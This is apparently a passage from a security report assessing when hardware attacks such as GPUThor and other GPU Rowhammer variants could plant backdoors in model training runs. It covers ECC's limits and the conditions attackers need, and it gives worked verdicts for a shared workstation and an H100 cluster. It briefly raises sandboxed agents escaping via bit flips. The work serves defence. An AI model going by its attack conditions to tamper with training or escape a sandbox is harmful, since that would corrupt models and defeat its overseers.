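Here m₁ and m₂ are the average power in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ measure how much the recordings vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recordings. A value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 usually counts as a leak.

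Whether a module passes depends on how many recordings the tester makes. Suppose the true difference between the groups is 1 per cent of the normal variation. With 10,000 recordings in each group, t would be about 0.7 and the module would pass, but with 405,000 in each, t would reach 4.5 and the module would fail. A pass therefore shows only that any leak of this kind is probably below a certain size, and an attacker who collects more recordings may still exploit it.

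ISO/IEC updated the methods in the 2024 edition but describe the assurance they provide as low to medium. They say a high level is out of reach because the tester cannot look inside the module. Attackers with more resources may succeed against a module that has passed. The tests also cover only the cryptographic operations and not, for example, keys that leak while moving across an internal connection.

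For a training cluster, a pass would be useful evidence about a component that signs attestation reports or checkpoint hashes. It would not show whether an attacker can learn a model's architecture or find its weights in memory, because neither the architecture nor the location of the weights is a cryptographic key. The tests also do not induce faults, so a module could pass all of them and still sit beside memory full of weak cells.

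### How the verdict on ECC expired

In July 2025, Nvidia told customers that GPUHammer had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", according to the notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Thirteen months later, GPUThor got past ECC on the same model of card by causing more bit flips, although the error-correcting code was no weaker.

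ECC on these cards appears to protect blocks of 16 bytes. If N flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

N² / 2B.

Four banks of an A6000 contain about 33.5 million blocks. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about one millionth, so ECC would almost certainly have repaired all eight. With GPUThor's 57,000 flips in the same amount of memory, the expected number is about 49, and Lin and colleagues found 53 in their tests with ECC off. The expected number of blocks with three flips, which can get past ECC silently, rises even faster, with the cube of the total number of flips.

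The advice was therefore safe only while attackers could cause few flips. The notice did not include a limit on flips, though one would have given some warning. At the average rate that Hu and colleagues reported for GDDRHammer in April 2026, hammering all 48 gigabytes of an A6000 would be expected to produce about 0.4 blocks with two flips, compared with 0.0001 at GPUHammer's rate. That month, Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow such attacks, although no one had yet demonstrated an attack that defeated it on a GPU. Researchers had bypassed similar codes in DDR3 main memory years earlier.

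Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August before publishing. Such delays are normal and give vendors time to respond. But for almost four months, an owner who searched the literature carefully could have wrongly concluded that no attack worked on a GPU with ECC.

### Five criteria for a verdict of infeasibility

No standard defines when a hardware attack on training counts as infeasible. The criteria below are this report's own. The description of the attacker comes from Common Criteria, and the rest is based on the successes and failures of published attacks.

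A claim that an attack is practically infeasible should state the attacker's access, time, knowledge and equipment, and the owner's card, memory, driver and settings. For example, "A user with one hour on an A6000 with ECC on cannot take over the host" is specific enough, whether or not it is true, whereas "GPUs with ECC are safe" names neither the attacker nor the card.

Calling an attack practically infeasible requires a blocking mechanism that someone has tested. The owner should be able to say which condition in the attack chain the attacker cannot meet, and why. An unexplained failure is not enough, because the next attacker may avoid whatever caused it. The test should also use the owner's configuration. For example, Lin and colleagues found cloud cards with ECC off, and tests with ECC on would not have shown whether those cards were protected.

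Testers should know about the defence and try to get around it. They should also show that their method works when the defence is absent, since otherwise they may only have shown that the method is poor. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, but its method was not known to work on any other card with the same type of memory. The number of attempts also matters, because even ten independent failures are compatible with a true success rate of 26 per cent.

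Any comparison of the effort needed for a hardware attack and for data poisoning has to involve the same attacker and the same goal. An outsider who can contribute images to a public dataset can poison it without touching the victim's computer, and would need a strong reason to try Rowhammer instead. A user with an account on the victim's machine but no write access to the data has more reason to try Rowhammer. This criterion alone can never establish that an attack is infeasible, but it helps the system's owner decide which attack to worry about first.

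Anyone who judges an attack practically infeasible should date the verdict, list the conditions for reopening it, and make someone responsible for checking them. The conditions should include a large rise in published bit-flip rates, the release of attack code, a change of hardware or settings, and any new way for outsiders to run programs on the machine.

### What the absence of known attacks shows

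Sims notes that researchers have studied Rowhammer for over a decade and that no one has reported its use in a real attack. This is some evidence that the risk is low, because criminals have had plenty of time to try it and many victims of a computer takeover investigate how it happened. If Rowhammer were a convenient way to take over computers, someone would probably have caught an attacker using it by now.

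The evidence is much weaker for backdoors, because a successful one gives the owner nothing to investigate. If k attacks have taken place and owners discover each one with probability d, the chance that they have discovered none is

(1 − d)^k.

With 50 attacks and a 10 per cent chance of discovering each, the chance that none is discovered is 0.5 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of discovering each, it is 61 per cent. The 1 per cent figure seems closer to the truth, because DeepVenom barely changed accuracy and few model owners replay their training runs or hash their weights at every step.

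Silent attacks could go unseen, but that is no reason to think that any have happened, and attackers have always had cheaper methods. Such attacks are most plausibly rare or nonexistent because few people have a reason to attempt them. This lack of motive does not bear on whether an attack would work, and it can change without any advance in hardware.

Owners could collect better evidence by replaying a random sample of past fine-tuning runs in full, though no such audit appears to exist. If an organization replayed 300 runs and found no unexplained differences, it could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that less than about 1 per cent of its past fine-tuning runs had been altered.

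### Verdict on a shared workstation

Suppose a university group fine-tunes a public image classifier on an RTX A6000. Other people have ordinary accounts on the machine and take turns using the card. One of them wants to plant a backdoor and can return to the machine for a week.

With ECC off, no condition in the chain stops this attacker. They have access, GPUThor supplies the bit flips, and they can take over the host in about a minute. Lin and colleagues report that the older hammering method needed 21.9 hours for the same takeover on this card, which was already short enough for a patient attacker. Control of the host then meets the conditions of location, timing and survival. The strongest claim the group can make is that no one has yet demonstrated the complete attack on a training run.

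The attack is not infeasible here either. Turning ECC on makes it slower and riskier, but the search for weak cells took four days, which is still less than a week. For the takeover with ECC on, the researchers assumed that the attacker had the card to themselves, because memory placement is then predictable. Users who take turns meet this condition, so the attacker could take over the host one night and wait for the group's next run.

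If a user gets only one hour on the card, hammering blindly would cause about one crash, and no published method finds and exploits a suitable error that quickly with ECC on. However, no one has reported trying to do it within an hour, and the more vulnerable A5000 has not been tested with ECC on. The evidence supports calling such an attack undemonstrated, but not infeasible.

If the group's training images are in a folder that other users can edit, poisoning them takes minutes and requires no special skill, so protecting that folder should come first.

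The detection link is the easiest one for the group to break. A fine-tuning run of a few hours is short enough to replay in full on a second machine with the same type of GPU. The other users should have no access to that machine, and it should get the data, code and pre-trained model from a trusted source. If it copied them from the workstation, an attacker with control of the host could have altered them first, and both runs would produce the same backdoor. The group should also deliberately change one weight in a test run to confirm that the replay exposes the change. With those precautions, an attacker confined to the workstation could still ruin a run, but planting a backdoor without detection would be practically infeasible. This would no longer hold if the attacker gained access to the second machine.

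### Verdict on a single-tenant cluster with HBM

Suppose a company trains a language model on its own cluster of H100 GPUs, which have HBM3 memory. No outside customers use the machines. The company hashes its data in advance, stores checkpoint hashes elsewhere, and replays the end of the run and a random 10 per cent of the rest on separate machines. The attacker is an outsider who cannot run programs on the cluster or enter the building.

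HBM is not immune to Rowhammer, so an attack can't be called practically infeasible just because the GPU uses it. No one has published a bit flip on a GPU with HBM, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia found none on HBM2e cards with GPUThor's patterns. But Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 chips on programmable boards that send commands directly to the memory, with refresh and ECC off. Every row they tested had bit flips, and in the worst row 247 of the 8,192 bits flipped. The most vulnerable row needed only 14,531 activations, which took 1.3 milliseconds. One chip contained an undocumented defence against Rowhammer, which they also bypassed.

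A GPU is much harder to attack, because the attacker cannot turn off refresh or ECC and has to go through the GPU's own memory controller. These obstacles may make the attack practically infeasible, but without a published test on an H100, the H100's memory type justifies only the claim that no one has demonstrated the attack.

The attacker's access is a much better basis for a verdict. All the Rowhammer attacks that have flipped bits on a GPU needed a program running on that GPU. The proposed remote attack through federated learning does not apply, because this cluster accepts no updates from outside clients. Planting a backdoor through Rowhammer is therefore practically infeasible for the stated outsider, whether or not the memory is vulnerable.

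The company has to check this assumption, because a cluster with one tenant may still run other people's code. The Next Web points out that downloaded models, software packages and sandboxed AI agents can all run on the GPU. A malicious package in the training program doesn't need Rowhammer, since it can change the weights directly. A package or agent confined to a sandbox on the same GPU would need a way out, and Rowhammer might provide one. Against that attacker, the company can say only that no one has demonstrated the attack on HBM.

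Replay gives some protection against both. A 10 per cent sample would probably miss changes confined to two or three segments, so replay may deter someone who fears discovery but does not make an undetected attack infeasible. The company may also have to allow small numerical differences between a replay and the original run, since Srivastava and colleagues' exact method does not yet cover distributed training. It could measure the detection rate by altering a few weights in copies of old checkpoints and counting how many changes its replays find.

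An employee with physical access could use voltage glitches or memory interposers, but no published work has tested what these could do to a training run on such a cluster. The employee may also have access to the data or the code. Replaying the run on separate machines helps only if the employee does not also control those machines.

The judgment that an attack by the outsider is practically infeasible should be reassessed if the company starts renting out spare capacity, lets untrusted agents use the training GPUs, or moves the replays onto the same cluster. A published bit flip on an HBM GPU would not change that judgment, because the outsider would still have no program on the cluster, but it would make the sandboxed package an urgent concern rather than a theoretical one.
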